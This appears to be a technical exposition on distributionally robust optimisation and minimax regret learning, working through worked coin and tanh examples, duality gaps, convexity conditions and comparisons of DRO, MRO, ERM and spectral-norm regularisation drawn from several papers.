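D(q) peaks at q = 0.24/0.32 = 0.75. The best response is f = 0.4, with R₁ = 0.3² = 0.09 and R₂ = 0.1² + 0.08 = 0.09. Both groups have positive weight and the maximal risk, which equals D(0.75).

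| q | Best f | R₁(f) | R₂(f), noise 0.25 | D(q), noise 0.25 | R₂(f), noise 0.08 | D(q), noise 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.0000 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.0925 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.1650 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.2175 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.2500 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In both versions, the slope of D at q equals R₂ − R₁ at the best response to q. A small increase in q moves weight from group 1 to group 2, which changes the weighted risk in proportion to R₂ − R₁. The best f also shifts slightly, but this has no first-order effect because f already minimizes the weighted risk. D therefore rises as long as group 2 has the higher risk, and it peaks where the two risks are equal, or at an end of the interval if they never are.

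For a noise level v below 0.16, the peak is at q = 0.5 + v/0.32. Without noise, equal weights are the hardest and f is 0.3. When v is 0.16 or more, all the weight is on group 2. Increasing v from 0 to 0.16 moves the robust prediction from 0.3 to 0.5 and raises group 1's risk from 0.04 to 0.16, even though the group means stay the same. The main reason to use regret instead of risk is that worst-case risk is sensitive to noise that no predictor can remove.

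A learner can also use the dual function to decide when to stop. Suppose training in the low-noise version has reached f = 0.42, with a robust risk of 0.102, and the current guess at the weighting is q = 0.7. Since D(0.7) = 0.090, the learner can verify that its robust risk is within about 0.013 of the best possible, without knowing the solution. This check usually can't be done for a deep network, because evaluating D requires the best predictor in the class for the given weighting, and training isn't guaranteed to find it.

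### Why the converse fails

By the proposition, the robust predictor minimises the risk under the hardest weighting, but a predictor can minimise that risk without being robust. Suppose two groups share a single input x, whose label is always 1 in group 1 and always 0 in group 2. They might be two communities that read the same comment, which only one of them finds offensive. The classifier sees only x, so it can choose only the probability p of answering 1. (Allowing any p from 0 to 1 makes the class convex.) The classifier's zero-one risk is 1 − p on group 1 and p on group 2.

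With weight q on group 2, the best classifier always answers with the label of the heavier group, so D(q) is the smaller of q and 1 − q. The hardest weighting is q = 0.5, with D(0.5) = 0.5. The robust risk is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is smallest at p = 0.5 and also equals 0.5 there. All the premises hold and the gap is zero. But under equal weights the risk is

0.5(1 − p) + 0.5p = 0.5 for every p.

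Under the hardest weighting, every classifier errs half the time, so every classifier is optimal. This includes the constant classifier p = 1, which is wrong on all of group 2 and so has a robust risk of 1. A learner who knew the hardest weighting exactly and ran ERM on it could still get this classifier.

Słowik and Bottou prove a weaker converse that always holds. Their calibrated problem subtracts a constant rᵢ from each group's risk and minimises the largest of the differences Rᵢ(f) − rᵢ. If f′ minimises the risk under some weighting, it solves this problem with rᵢ = Rᵢ(f′). These constants make every difference zero at f′. No predictor can make them all negative, because it would then have a lower risk than f′ on every group, and so on the mixture that f′ minimises. For the constant classifier, the constants are 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2, so it is robust only if total failure on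 group 2 counts as no worse than zero risk on group 1. In the coin example, ERM's f = 0.14 is robust only if one accepts a risk on group 2 that is 0.378 higher than on group 1. Choosing a fixed weighting therefore amounts to deciding which disparities are acceptable, even if nobody made that decision deliberately.

### What restores the converse

The converse holds if only one predictor in F minimises the risk under the hardest weighting, because the robust predictor is a minimiser by the proposition. There is only one minimiser if the weighted risk R(f, q\*) is strictly convex in f, which means that the straight line between any two points on its graph lies strictly above the graph in between. If there were two, a predictor halfway between them would have a lower risk than either.

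Zero-one risk is linear in p, so it is convex but not strictly convex. Cross-entropy is strictly convex, which fixes the problem in the example. Under equal weights, the risk becomes −0.5 log p − 0.5 log(1 − p), which has its only minimum, 0.69, at p = 0.5, and the constant classifier has infinite risk. Squared error also has its only minimum at p = 0.5.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) rely on this condition in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*. They study a learner with labelled data from several sources, such as hospitals, but only unlabelled data from the target, where the model will be used. The opponent mixes the sources' relations between input and label but keeps the target's inputs. With a linear model and cross-entropy, the risk is strictly convex under every weighting, so the robust model is unique and the learner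 can find it by maximising the dual function over the weights, then minimising the risk under those weights.

Fixing the inputs matters because strict convexity of the loss in each prediction doesn't make the minimiser unique when some predictions have no weight. In the original coin example, with noise 0.25, suppose the input now reveals the group. The predictor then consists of two numbers, f₁ for the constant and f₂ for the coin, and the sensible choice is 0.1 and 0.5. The dual function is D(q) = 0.25q, which again peaks at q = 1. Under that weighting f₁ has no effect on the risk, so a minimiser may set it to 1, which gives group 1 a risk of 0.81. Minimising robust risk rules out f₁ = 1 but doesn't single out f₁ = 0.1, since any f₁ from 0 to 0.6 leaves the maximum at 0.25. This can't happen in the setting of Guo and colleagues, because every weighting covers the same inputs.

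A unique predictor can still have many hardest weightings. If two groups have the same distribution, only their total weight matters, and the opponent can split it between them in any way. With finite data, the estimated weights can also be unstable when two groups are nearly the same. Guo and colleagues simulated two sources with 400 labelled examples each and repeated the estimation 500 times. When the sources were almost alike, the estimated weight of the first source varied widely between 0 and 1 across runs. When the sources differed strongly in only a few coefficients, most of the estimates were close to zero. A large estimated weight is therefore weak evidence that a group is intrinsically hard. The instability also affects the predictor. In both cases, the estimated coefficient they tracked was not normally distributed, so the usual confidence intervals for a robust model are unreliable.

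## When no single weighting is enough

The proof that a robust predictor is also the best predictor for one fixed weighting assumes that the set of weightings, the class of predictors and the risk on each group are all convex.

A gap is easier to close by enlarging the set of weightings than by making changes on the learner's side. Suppose the opponent in the low-noise coin example can choose either group but not a mixture of the two. The best predictor for group 1 has a risk of 0 on that group, and the best predictor for group 2 has a risk of 0.08 on that group, so an opponent who goes first can force a risk of at most 0.08. The robust risk is 0.09, which leaves a gap of 0.01. Allowing mixtures closes the gap without raising the learner's worst-case risk, since no mixture has a higher risk than the worst group.

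### A choice between two predictors

Agarwal and Zhang use a version of the coin example with noise 0.25, in which the learner may choose only f = 0.3 or f = 0.6. A predictor's regret on a group is then its risk minus the lower of the two predictors' risks on that group, so the benchmarks are 0.04 on group 1 and 0.26 on group 2.

| f | R₁(f) | R₂(f) | Regret on group 1 | Regret on group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
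| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

A learner who must commit to one number does best with f = 0.3, which guarantees a regret of at most 0.03. If the opponent goes first and puts weight q on group 2, the average regret is 0.03q for f = 0.3 and 0.21(1 − q) for f = 0.6, and the learner picks whichever is smaller. The opponent maximizes the smaller one by choosing q = 7/8, where both equal 0.02625. The duality gap is therefore 0.03 − 0.02625 = 0.00375.

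The learner can close this gap by randomising. If it picks f = 0.6 with probability 1/8 and f = 0.3 otherwise, its expected regret is 0.21/8 = 0.02625 on group 1 and 0.03 · 7/8 = 0.02625 on group 2. Expected regret is linear in the probabilities, so von Neumann's theorem applies even though the class has only two members.

A finite class does not always have a gap. If the objective is risk instead of regret, f = 0.6 and q = 1 form a saddle point with value 0.26, and randomising does not help. If the noise is reduced to 0.08, the gap returns. The best single choice is then f = 0.3, with a robust risk of 0.12, while picking f = 0.6 one time in three gives an expected risk of 0.11 on both groups.

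Gaps can also be much larger. In the earlier example, where only one of two communities finds a comment offensive, a learner limited to the two constant classifiers has a robust risk of 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin lowers that risk to 1/2.

### What the random choice guarantees

The expected regret of 0.02625 is an average over the learner's draws and assumes that the opponent commits before seeing the draw. An opponent who sees the draw picks group 2 after f = 0.3 and group 1 after f = 0.6. The expected regret is then 7/8 · 0.03 + 1/8 · 0.21 = 0.0525, which is worse than the 0.03 from always using f = 0.3. This matters when people can probe a deployed model before deciding what to send it.

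How often the learner draws also matters. If it draws once before deployment, there is a one-in-eight chance that group 1 has a regret of 0.21 for as long as the model is in use. Drawing again for every test example avoids this, but the model may then give different answers to two identical patients. That may be unacceptable in medicine or lending, even if the average is slightly better.

Averaging the predictions is better than drawing one of them, if the class contains the average. The average prediction here is 7/8 · 0.3 + 1/8 · 0.6 = 0.3375. Under squared error, its risk on each group is lower than the randomised learner's by the variance of the draw, about 0.0098. In the low-noise version, averaging gives f = 0.4, the robust predictor from the previous section, and lowers the risk from 0.11 to 0.09.

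### An equality that needs convexity

To compute the predictor with the smallest worst-case regret, Agarwal and Zhang first rewrite the problem using their equation (11), which equates the value for a learner who picks one predictor with the value for a learner who may randomise. In their own two-predictor example, the value is 0.03 without randomising and 0.02625 with it. Taken literally, the equation therefore needs either a randomised learner on both sides or a convex class with a convex loss. In a convex class, the learner can replace any random choice of predictor with the average prediction. With a convex loss, this average has no higher risk on any group than the random choice has in expectation, so randomising brings no advantage.

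The omission has little effect on Agarwal and Zhang's results. Their bounds on the regret of the learned predictor do not rely on equation (11), and their algorithm returns a distribution over predictors, for which the randomised value is the right one. They assume a convex class elsewhere, to prove faster learning rates for squared error, and note that any class becomes convex once all averages of its members are added.

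They use the equation to support their Proposition 11, that some weighting makes the minimax-regret predictor optimal for ordinary weighted risk. The proposition's conclusion holds in the two-predictor example even though the equation fails. At q = 7/8, f = 0.3 and f = 0.6 both have a weighted risk of 0.25875, and for any smaller q, f = 0.3 is strictly better. But as in the previous section, the tie means that ERM on the hardest weighting could just as well return f = 0.6, which has a regret of 0.21.

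For finite classes in general, however, the proposition is false. Consider three predictors with these risks:

| Predictor | Risk on group 1 | Risk on group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The smallest risk on each group is 0, so regret equals risk, and C has the lowest worst-case risk. But with weight q on group 2, A has a weighted risk of q and B has 1 − q. One of these is always 0.5 or less, so no reweighting of the two groups will make ERM choose C.

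### Stationary points in place of minima

A neural network's class of functions is usually not convex, since the average of two networks' outputs may not be the output of any network of the same size. An ensemble can still average the outputs. If the predictor may be any function of the input, convexity is fully restored, as the section on log loss and squared loss explains. But training a single network adjusts its parameters, and its risk is not convex in those, so ordinary training may find only a local minimum, a point with lower risk than the points near it.

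Słowik and Bottou ask how much of the link between robust solutions and weightings survives locally. Write Rᵢ(θ) for the risk on group i of the predictor with parameters θ, and ∇Rᵢ(θ) for its gradient, the vector of its slopes. Their Theorem 1 covers finitely many groups with differentiable risks. If θ\* is a local minimum of the largest group risk, there is a weighting q with

q₁∇R₁(θ\*) + … + qₘ∇Rₘ(θ\*) = 0.

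The set of all weighted averages of the gradients is convex. Suppose it does not contain zero, and let u be its point closest to zero. Every gradient then has a positive inner product with u, so a small step in the direction −u lowers the risk on every group. That step also lowers the largest risk, which contradicts θ\* being a local minimum. A version for infinitely many distributions matters for adversarial perturbations.

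In the low-noise coin example, the slope of R₁ at f = 0.4 is 0.6 and the slope of R₂ is −0.2. Weights of 0.25 on R₁ and 0.75 on R₂ make the slopes cancel, and these are the hardest weighting found earlier.

However, Theorem 1 guarantees only a stationary point of the mixture's risk, which might be a minimum, a maximum or neither. Theorem 3 is the local form of the weaker converse in the previous section, and it requires a minimum. If θ′ is a local minimum of some mixture's risk, it is also a local minimum of the calibrated problem with constants rᵢ = Rᵢ(θ′). (Other constants turn that problem into one about regret, which the next section covers.) With convex risks, every stationary point is a global minimum, so this difference between the theorems disappears.

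### A robust minimum at the top of a hill

Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter and two groups in which the distinction matters. With their small constant set to 0.01, the risks are

R₁(θ) = tanh(1 + θ) + 0.01θ²,
R₂(θ) = tanh(1 − θ) + 0.01θ².

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, and the quadratic term only ensures that each risk has a minimum. Some values are negative, but adding 1 to both functions would fix that without affecting the argument. One figure caption in the paper prints tanh(1 + w) for both functions, where w is the parameter. This must be a misprint, because the larger risk would then have a slope of 0.42 at zero and no minimum there. The minus sign appears in the paper's appendix and in the published version, *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022).

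| θ | R₁(θ) | R₂(θ) | Larger of the two | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.76 | −0.87 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 2.76 | 1.08 | −0.87 | 1.08 | 0.10 |

Group 1 has the higher risk to the right of zero and group 2 has the higher risk to the left, and in each case that risk keeps rising as θ moves away from zero. The robust choice is therefore θ = 0, with a robust risk of 0.76. The slopes there are 0.42 and −0.42, which cancel only under equal weights, as Theorem 1 requires. Both curves also bend downwards there, each with a second derivative of −0.62, so any mixture of them does too, and no weighting makes the robust solution even a local minimum. The equal mixture has a local maximum at θ = 0 and its minima at about ±2.76.

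The dual function is concave and the example is symmetric, so the hardest weighting is q = 0.5, where the dual function equals 0.10. The duality gap is about 0.66, which is most of the robust risk. Choosing between θ = −2.76 and θ = 2.76 with a fair coin gives both groups an expected risk of 0.10, but either choice leaves one group with a risk of 1.08.

Sagawa and colleagues construct a similar failure with two training examples and one parameter between 0 and 1. The robust solution has a loss of at most 0.6 on either example. However the two examples are weighted, the parameter that minimises the weighted loss has a loss of 1.0 on one of them. In the table of three predictors, C also has a worst-case risk of 0.6, and A and B each have a worst-case risk of 1.0. Weighting individual examples is more flexible than weighting groups, but it still can't recover the robust solution.

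### Why the usual algorithms miss it

Many algorithms for DRO look for a saddle point by adjusting the weights. The one that Słowik and Bottou analyse alternates between training the model under the current weights and shifting weight towards the groups with the highest risk. If it starts to the right of zero with equal weights, θ settles near 2.76. Group 1 has the higher risk there, so its weight goes up. The minimum moves left, but R₁ stays above 1 throughout. When the weight on group 1 passes about 0.93, the minimum on the right disappears and training moves θ to about −3. Group 2 then has the higher risk, so the weights start to move back. θ keeps jumping from one side to the other and never settles at zero.

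Słowik and Bottou also consider other things that can happen when the algorithm raises a group's weight. Usually the model moves to a nearby minimum with a lower risk on that group, just as in the convex case. It might instead escape to a better region, where the risk is lower under both the old and the new weights, although they argue that this does not happen in practice. They worry most about a group whose weight keeps growing while its risk stays high. The model may then be unable to do well on that group even when trained on it alone, and DRO can't help.

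They conclude that, in practice, running such an algorithm hardly differs from minimising the risk on a well-chosen mixture. This conclusion applies only to that kind of algorithm, and other methods can find the robust minimum in the tanh example. One is to move down the slope of the currently worst group's risk in ever smaller steps, which always moves θ towards zero. This may not be practical for large networks, since Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier method, which picked the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings.

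### Does this happen in deep networks?

Słowik and Bottou doubt that this happens often. They cite measurements by Sagun and colleagues (2018), who found that the loss surface along a network's training path is very flat except in a few directions, where it curves upwards. It also curves downwards in some directions, but only weakly. In the first version of their paper, Słowik and Bottou call it "a safe bet" that having many more parameters often solves the problem. In the published version, they write more cautiously that a definitive statement needs more evidence and a formal framework.

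The caution is justified because gradient descent moves away from points like θ = 0, so measurements along its path are unlikely to show whether such points exist elsewhere. Also, the tanh example fails because of the curvature of one particular mixture at the robust solution, and a flat average loss somewhere else is weak evidence about that curvature. Still, weak downward curvature does less harm than the strong curvature in the example, since training would leave such a point only slowly.

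The argument from many parameters is stronger. If the tanh model had a separate parameter for each group, it could reach a low risk on both, and the conflict would disappear. But a network that fits every training example has almost no training loss on any group, whatever the weights, so DRO and reweighting lose most of their purpose. The conflict can return when regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters, stops the network from fitting every example.

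Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with regularised networks leave the question open. Sampling the groups equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, as reported earlier, the difference was much larger. But equal sampling is only one possible weighting, and a better one might have matched group DRO. Retraining the network from scratch with group DRO's final weights would be a more informative comparison. If the retrained network were much less robust, non-convexity would be a plausible explanation.

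## Worst-case regret in place of worst-case risk

Even when the game has a saddle point and an algorithm finds it, the robust predictor may be a poor choice. Słowik and Bottou describe a group whose examples come from bad cameras. Its risk is higher than the other groups' under any predictor, so DRO in effect trains for that group alone. Even a small gain on its images then justifies a loss on the other groups' images, until those groups do about as badly. Ideally, the data collection would be fixed, but often only the existing data is available.

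Agarwal and Zhang instead propose minimax regret optimisation (MRO), which selects the predictor whose largest regret over the uncertainty set is smallest. In their Proposition 1, the learner chooses between f = 0.3 and f = 0.6 from the previous section. DRO selects f = 0.6 because this predictor lowers the coin group's risk by 0.03, although its worst-case regret is 0.21. MRO selects f = 0.3, whose worst-case regret is 0.03.

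### Equal regrets in the coin example

Now let f be any number from 0 to 1 again. The regret is (f − 0.1)² on the constant group and (f − 0.5)² on the coin group. As f goes from 0.1 to 0.5, the first rises and the second falls, so the worst-case regret, which is the larger of the two, is smallest where they are equal, at f = 0.3.

| f | Method | R₁(f) | R₂(f) | Regret on group 1 | Regret on group 2 |
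|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | ERM, nine in ten from group 1 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | MRO | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.46 | ERM, nine in ten from group 2 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | DRO | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Moving from DRO's f = 0.5 to MRO's f = 0.3 raises the coin group's risk by 0.04 and lowers the constant group's by 0.12. Whether that is an improvement depends on the application. If no group's risk may exceed 0.27, f = 0.3 is unacceptable, even though most of the coin group's risk is unavoidable.

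MRO's prediction is the same at every noise level, because the noise that moved the DRO prediction cancels out of the regret. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows the same cancellation in linear regression. The risk of a coefficient vector on a group is the group's noise variance plus the vector's squared distance from the group's best coefficients, in a metric that depends on the group's inputs. The regret is only the squared distance.

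Agarwal and Zhang's guarantees for MRO and DRO differ in a similar way. When several distributions share a mean but have different variances, Agarwal and Zhang bound MRO's risk under each distribution by that distribution's own variance plus an estimation error. They bound DRO's risk by the largest variance in the set plus the same error. Comparing these upper bounds somewhat overstates the practical difference, since both methods would find the common mean with unlimited data.

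### Averaging regrets to get a saddle point

The saddle-point argument for risk needs a payoff that is linear in the weighting, and regret is not. On a mixture with weighting q, the regret of f is R(f, q) − D(q), where D is the dual function defined earlier. The first term is linear in q and D is concave, so the difference is convex. In the coin example it equals

(f − 0.1 − 0.4q)²,

the squared distance between f and the mean of the mixed population. At f = 0.3 this is 0.04 when either group has all the weight and 0 when they have equal weight.

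A convex function on the simplex is largest at a corner, so a learner who goes first can still ignore the mixtures and consider only the m groups. But if the opponent goes first and picks a mixture, the learner answers with the mean of that mixture and has zero regret. The max-min value is therefore 0, while the min-max value is 0.04.

To close this gap, we average the groups' regrets instead of computing the regret on their mixture. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, write the payoff as

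q₁[R₁(f) − R₁\*] + … + qₘ[Rₘ(f) − Rₘ\*],

where the baseline Rᵢ\* is the smallest risk that any predictor in the class has on group i. The baselines are fixed numbers, so this payoff is linear in q. It agrees with the regret at the corners, which means that the learner's problem is unchanged. Between the corners it is at least as large, because it compares f with someone who knows which group each example comes from, while D(q) is the risk of someone who knows only the proportions.

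If the class and the risks are convex, the minimax theorem now applies as it did for risk. The MRO predictor is therefore a best response to one fixed weighting, the one that maximises

D(q) − q₁R₁\* − … − qₘRₘ\*.

This difference is the extra risk from using one predictor for all the groups. In the coin example it is 0.16q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of 0.04 at q = 0.5, where the best response is f = 0.3. The hardest weighting for risk was q = 1, because risk also includes the coin's noise. The equalisation rule also applies to regret, so all groups with positive weight have the same regret at the solution. Equal weights are hardest here only because the two regret curves have the same shape. In general, finding the weights requires solving the game.

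When the opponent may reweight individual examples, regret no longer removes all the noise. For weights capped at B, Agarwal and Zhang adapt the dual formula for robust risk to give

worst-case regret = max over f′ of min over η of η + B · E[(loss(f) − loss(f′) − η)₊].

This is the mean of the worst 1/B share of the differences in loss between f and a rival f′, with the rival chosen to make that mean as large as possible. On the coin group alone with B = 2, the opponent again keeps only the examples with outcome 1. The rival f′ = 1 predicts those perfectly, so the regret of f = 0.3 equals its robust risk of 0.49. The coin's randomness is unavoidable only if the opponent cannot select examples by their outcomes.

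### The choice of benchmark

Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, credit the regret criterion to Savage, who introduced it in 1951 in response to the conservatism of Wald's worst-case approach. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, distinguish two versions, which compare a decision with different benchmarks. Ex-ante regret, the kind we have used so far, compares f with the best predictor for the distribution, so it leaves out the loss that the coin's noise makes unavoidable. Ex-post regret compares f with the best decision for each outcome. In the coin example, someone who already knows the outcome predicts it exactly and loses nothing, so ex-post regret equals risk, and minimising its largest value gives DRO's f = 0.5.

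Another choice is to use one common baseline predictor for every group. Mo and colleagues discuss an existing method for linear regression that does this, and note that it pulls the solution towards the baseline. In the coin example, a baseline of 0 gives f = 0.1 and a baseline of 1 gives f = 0.5. Using each group's own best predictor avoids picking a baseline in advance.

All these choices amount to different offsets rᵢ in Słowik and Bottou's calibrated DRO problem. Equal offsets give ordinary DRO, and rᵢ = Rᵢ\* gives MRO. In the coin example, set the constant group's offset to 0 and write r for the coin group's. For r between 0.09 and 0.41, the two differences are equal at

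f = (0.49 − r)/0.8,

which is also the solution. At r = 0.25 this gives MRO's f = 0.3, at r = 0.17 it gives 0.4, and any r below 0.09 gives DRO's 0.5.

Słowik and Bottou recommend setting each group's offset to the lowest risk the model can achieve on that group alone. This produces a single system that does almost as well on each group as a system trained only for that group. They also say that, before running DRO, the developer should decide whether those lowest risks are acceptable and, if they are not, find out why the model does so badly on the worst groups. The regret criterion lacks this check because it compares a predictor only with others in the same class. If the class is too simple for one group, or the inputs carry little information about it, the resulting loss counts as unavoidable. For example, a medical model with a 40% error rate on a group would have zero regret there if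 no model in its class could do better on that group.

### Removing an option nobody chose

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which DRO arguably makes the better choice. It has two groups and three predictors. The table below lists the predictors' risks when the small constant ε in the example is set to 0.01, and its last two columns show the effect of deleting f₁.

| Predictor | Risks on groups 1 and 2 | Regrets | Worst regret | Regrets without f₁ | Worst regret without f₁ |
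|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0, 1 | 0, 0.6 | 0.6 | – | – |
| f₂ | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.51, 0.4 | 0.51, 0 | 0.51 | 0.01, 0 | 0.01 |

With all three predictors available, MRO selects f₂ by a margin of 0.01, although f₃ is far better on group 2 and almost as good on group 1. DRO selects f₃. (Agarwal and Zhang write that f₂'s regret is larger on group 1, but by their numbers it is 0.5 on both groups, which doesn't change MRO's choice.)

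The example also shows that MRO's choice between two predictors can depend on which others are available. Neither criterion selects f₁, but deleting it raises the baseline on group 1 from 0 to 0.5, and MRO then switches from f₂ to f₃, even though the risks of both are unchanged. This can't happen with DRO, because a predictor's robust risk does not depend on the other predictors.

Randomising removes the paradox from this example, because the best randomised strategy uses f₁ about 46% of the time and f₃ otherwise, so f₁ is no longer an unused option. But menu dependence remains in convex classes. If we forbid predictions below 0.2 in the coin example, the baseline on the constant group rises from 0 to 0.01 and the MRO prediction moves from 0.3 to 0.3125, even though the original prediction was already above 0.2. The shift is small here, but a class of neural networks has no natural boundary,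 so adding capacity may change the objective even if the final predictor doesn't use the extra capacity.

One defence of MRO is that f₁ shows a risk of 0.5 on group 1 is avoidable, which gives someone who cares about avoidable loss a reason to respond. This defence fails if f₁ has zero risk because of overfitting. Agarwal and Zhang say that such situations may arise in practice when the best predictors for different distributions vary greatly, potentially because of overfitting. Because f₁ also fails completely on group 2, nobody would deploy it, and its risk on group 1 is a demanding baseline for a predictor that has to serve both groups.

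### Baselines estimated from data

In practice the learner has to estimate Rᵢ\*, and small groups give little data for this. A large network trained only on the 56 waterbirds photographed on land could reach a training loss near zero by memorising them. If it can do the same for every group, all the estimated baselines are near zero, and MRO on the training data is the same as DRO. In the coin example, underestimating the coin group's baseline by 0.08 moves the prediction from 0.3 to 0.4, and an error of 0.16 moves it to DRO's 0.5.

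If each baseline is wrong by at most e, the worst-case regret we compute for any predictor is also wrong by at most e. The predictor that minimises the computed value therefore has a true worst-case regret within 2e of the best possible. In the case above, e = 0.08 and the worst-case regret rises from 0.04 to 0.09, an increase of 0.05 against a bound of 0.16.

Using the same examples to estimate a predictor's risk and its baseline also helps, because some of the errors cancel. Suppose 100 tosses of the coin give 55 ones. On those tosses, the average loss of f exceeds the smallest average loss any number achieves by exactly (f − 0.55)², so the only remaining error is in the estimated mean, 0.55. Zhang and colleagues use a similar subtraction in their algorithm. It trains an additional model for each group and, for each example it draws, subtracts the loss of that group's model from the loss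 of the shared model. The group models are imperfect, so the estimated baselines are biased, but the bias shrinks as those models improve. Their proof that the method converges at a nearly optimal rate assumes convex risks.

For deep networks, training on one group alone might not find the best predictor for that group. If the final system has a lower risk on some group than that group's baseline, Słowik and Bottou propose lowering the baseline to match. This is most likely to happen for small groups, where a shared model can learn from the other groups' data. Agarwal and Zhang also propose a scaled version of MRO, which divides each regret by a factor that is larger when the data determine that regret less precisely. This prevents a distribution far from the training data from setting the error bound for all the others.

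### Linear regression under a Wasserstein shift

*Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (Nietert and Kuhn, 2026) gives the largest known differences between DRO and MRO in a standard problem. The predictors multiply p inputs by a matrix A to predict m responses, and the squared error is summed over the responses. The training and test distributions may be up to ε apart in 2-Wasserstein distance, so an opponent can move both inputs and responses. Nietert and Kuhn measure a method by its worst regret on the test distribution.

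For small ε, the lowest worst-case regret that any method can guarantee is approximately κε², with a condition number

κ = 1 + λ_max(AAᵀ + Σ_E / λ_min(Σ_X)).

Here A is the best predictor for the reference distribution, Σ_E and Σ_X are the second-moment matrices of its errors and of the inputs, and λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. With one input and one response this reduces to

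κ = 1 + a² + σ²/s²,

where a is the best coefficient, σ² the noise variance and s² the mean square of the input. Each term corresponds to a way of spending the budget ε. The opponent can add a little of the input to the response, which gives the 1, or rescale the input, which gives a². It can also mix some of the noise into the input, which gives σ²/s². The noise then becomes part of the relation between input and response, and a better predictor could have used it. Noise therefore affects worst-case regret in this problem even though each regret subtracts the unavoidable loss. If a, σ and s are all 1, then κ = 3, and a shift of 0.1 costs at least about 0.03.

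Nietert and Kuhn compare ERM, DRO and MRO with a fourth method, which they call spectral-norm regularisation (SNR). SNR adds a penalty of ε²‖A‖² to the ordinary risk, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch an input vector. The table gives each method's worst regret over all problems with a condition number of at most κ, for κ ≥ 2 and up to constant factors.

| Method | Worst-case regret | Best possible rate? | Computation |
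|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | unbounded | no | closed formula |
| DRO | (√min(p, m) · κ + √(mκ)) · ε² | no | convex problem |
| MRO | κε² | yes | convex problem |
| SNR | κε² | yes | accelerated gradient method |

DRO thus falls short by a factor of √min(p, m) + √(m/κ), which doubles when the numbers of inputs and responses both quadruple. To see how ERM fails, suppose every response is zero at test time, but in the training data one input barely varies, and that slight variation correlates with tiny responses. Least squares then fits an enormous coefficient to that input, which causes large errors once the input varies by an ordinary amount.

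In the examples that prove DRO's shortfall, independent noise affects many responses, and the opponent shrinks one input. The noisy responses determine the smallest robust risk, and only predictors with an inflated coefficient on the shrunken input attain it. The noise adds the same amount to every predictor's risk on the test distribution, so it cancels out of the regret there, but it still leads DRO to a worse predictor.

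DRO's shortfall disappears in many ordinary problems. DRO is within a constant factor of the best rate when there is a single response, or when there are many responses but most of the noise lies in a few directions. When ε² is at most a sixteenth of λ_min(Σ_X), all four methods achieve κε² up to constants. So MRO has an advantage only when there are many noisy responses and the shift is large compared with the variation in the weakest input direction.

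SNR attains the best rate without computing any worst case. Nietert and Kuhn prove that when the distribution changes, the square root of a predictor's regret changes by at most (2√κ + ‖A‖) times the distance between the old and new distributions. A predictor with low regret on the training data and a small ‖A‖ therefore has low regret on every nearby distribution.

The experiments use synthetic data based on the construction used to prove DRO's shortfall. There are m inputs and m responses, and the correct coefficient matrix is the identity. Every response except the first is noisy, and the opponent shrinks the first input in the training data to m^(−1/4) of its size. For m = 200, the input shrinks to 27% of its size, and least squares with unlimited data fits a coefficient of 3.8 instead of 1, for a regret of about 7.6. As the total number of inputs and responses rose from 20 to 400, DRO's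 regret grew roughly with the square root of that total, while the regret of MRO and SNR stayed about the same.

That experiment gave each method the correct radius. In a second experiment, with 400 dimensions, Nietert and Kuhn varied the radius from a tenth of the true shift to twenty times the true shift. SNR did best when the radius was too small, and MRO did best at most of the radii above the true shift. At very large radii, ERM did better than all three robust methods. Since the data were designed to expose a weakness of DRO, the results confirm the theory but don't indicate how common the problem is. Nietert and Kuhn stress that the differences need not hold universally.

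### When ERM already minimises worst-case regret

Fiechtner and Blanchet show that, for Wasserstein balls centred on the training distribution, MRO often gives the same or nearly the same decision as ERM. If the loss is smooth enough and ERM has a unique solution, the difference between the two decisions vanishes faster than the radius δ as δ shrinks, whereas the DRO decision typically differs from ERM's in proportion to δ. For strictly convex quadratic losses and Wasserstein distances of order 2 or more, ERM minimises worst-case regret exactly, at every radius.

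Estimating a mean under squared error illustrates the exact result. If outcomes may be any real number and the training mean is μ, a shift of size δ can move the mean by up to δ in either direction. The worst-case regret of a prediction f is (|f − μ| + δ)², which is smallest at f = μ, the ERM prediction. Mixtures of groups usually lack this symmetry. In the coin example where nine in ten examples come from the constant group, the training mean is 0.14 but the possible test means range from 0.1 to 0.5, so ERM and MRO differ.

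The exact result does not contradict Nietert and Kuhn, who point out that it requires the loss to be jointly quadratic in the decision and the uncertain quantities. The squared loss in linear regression fails this condition because the error ax − y multiplies the coefficient by an uncertain input.

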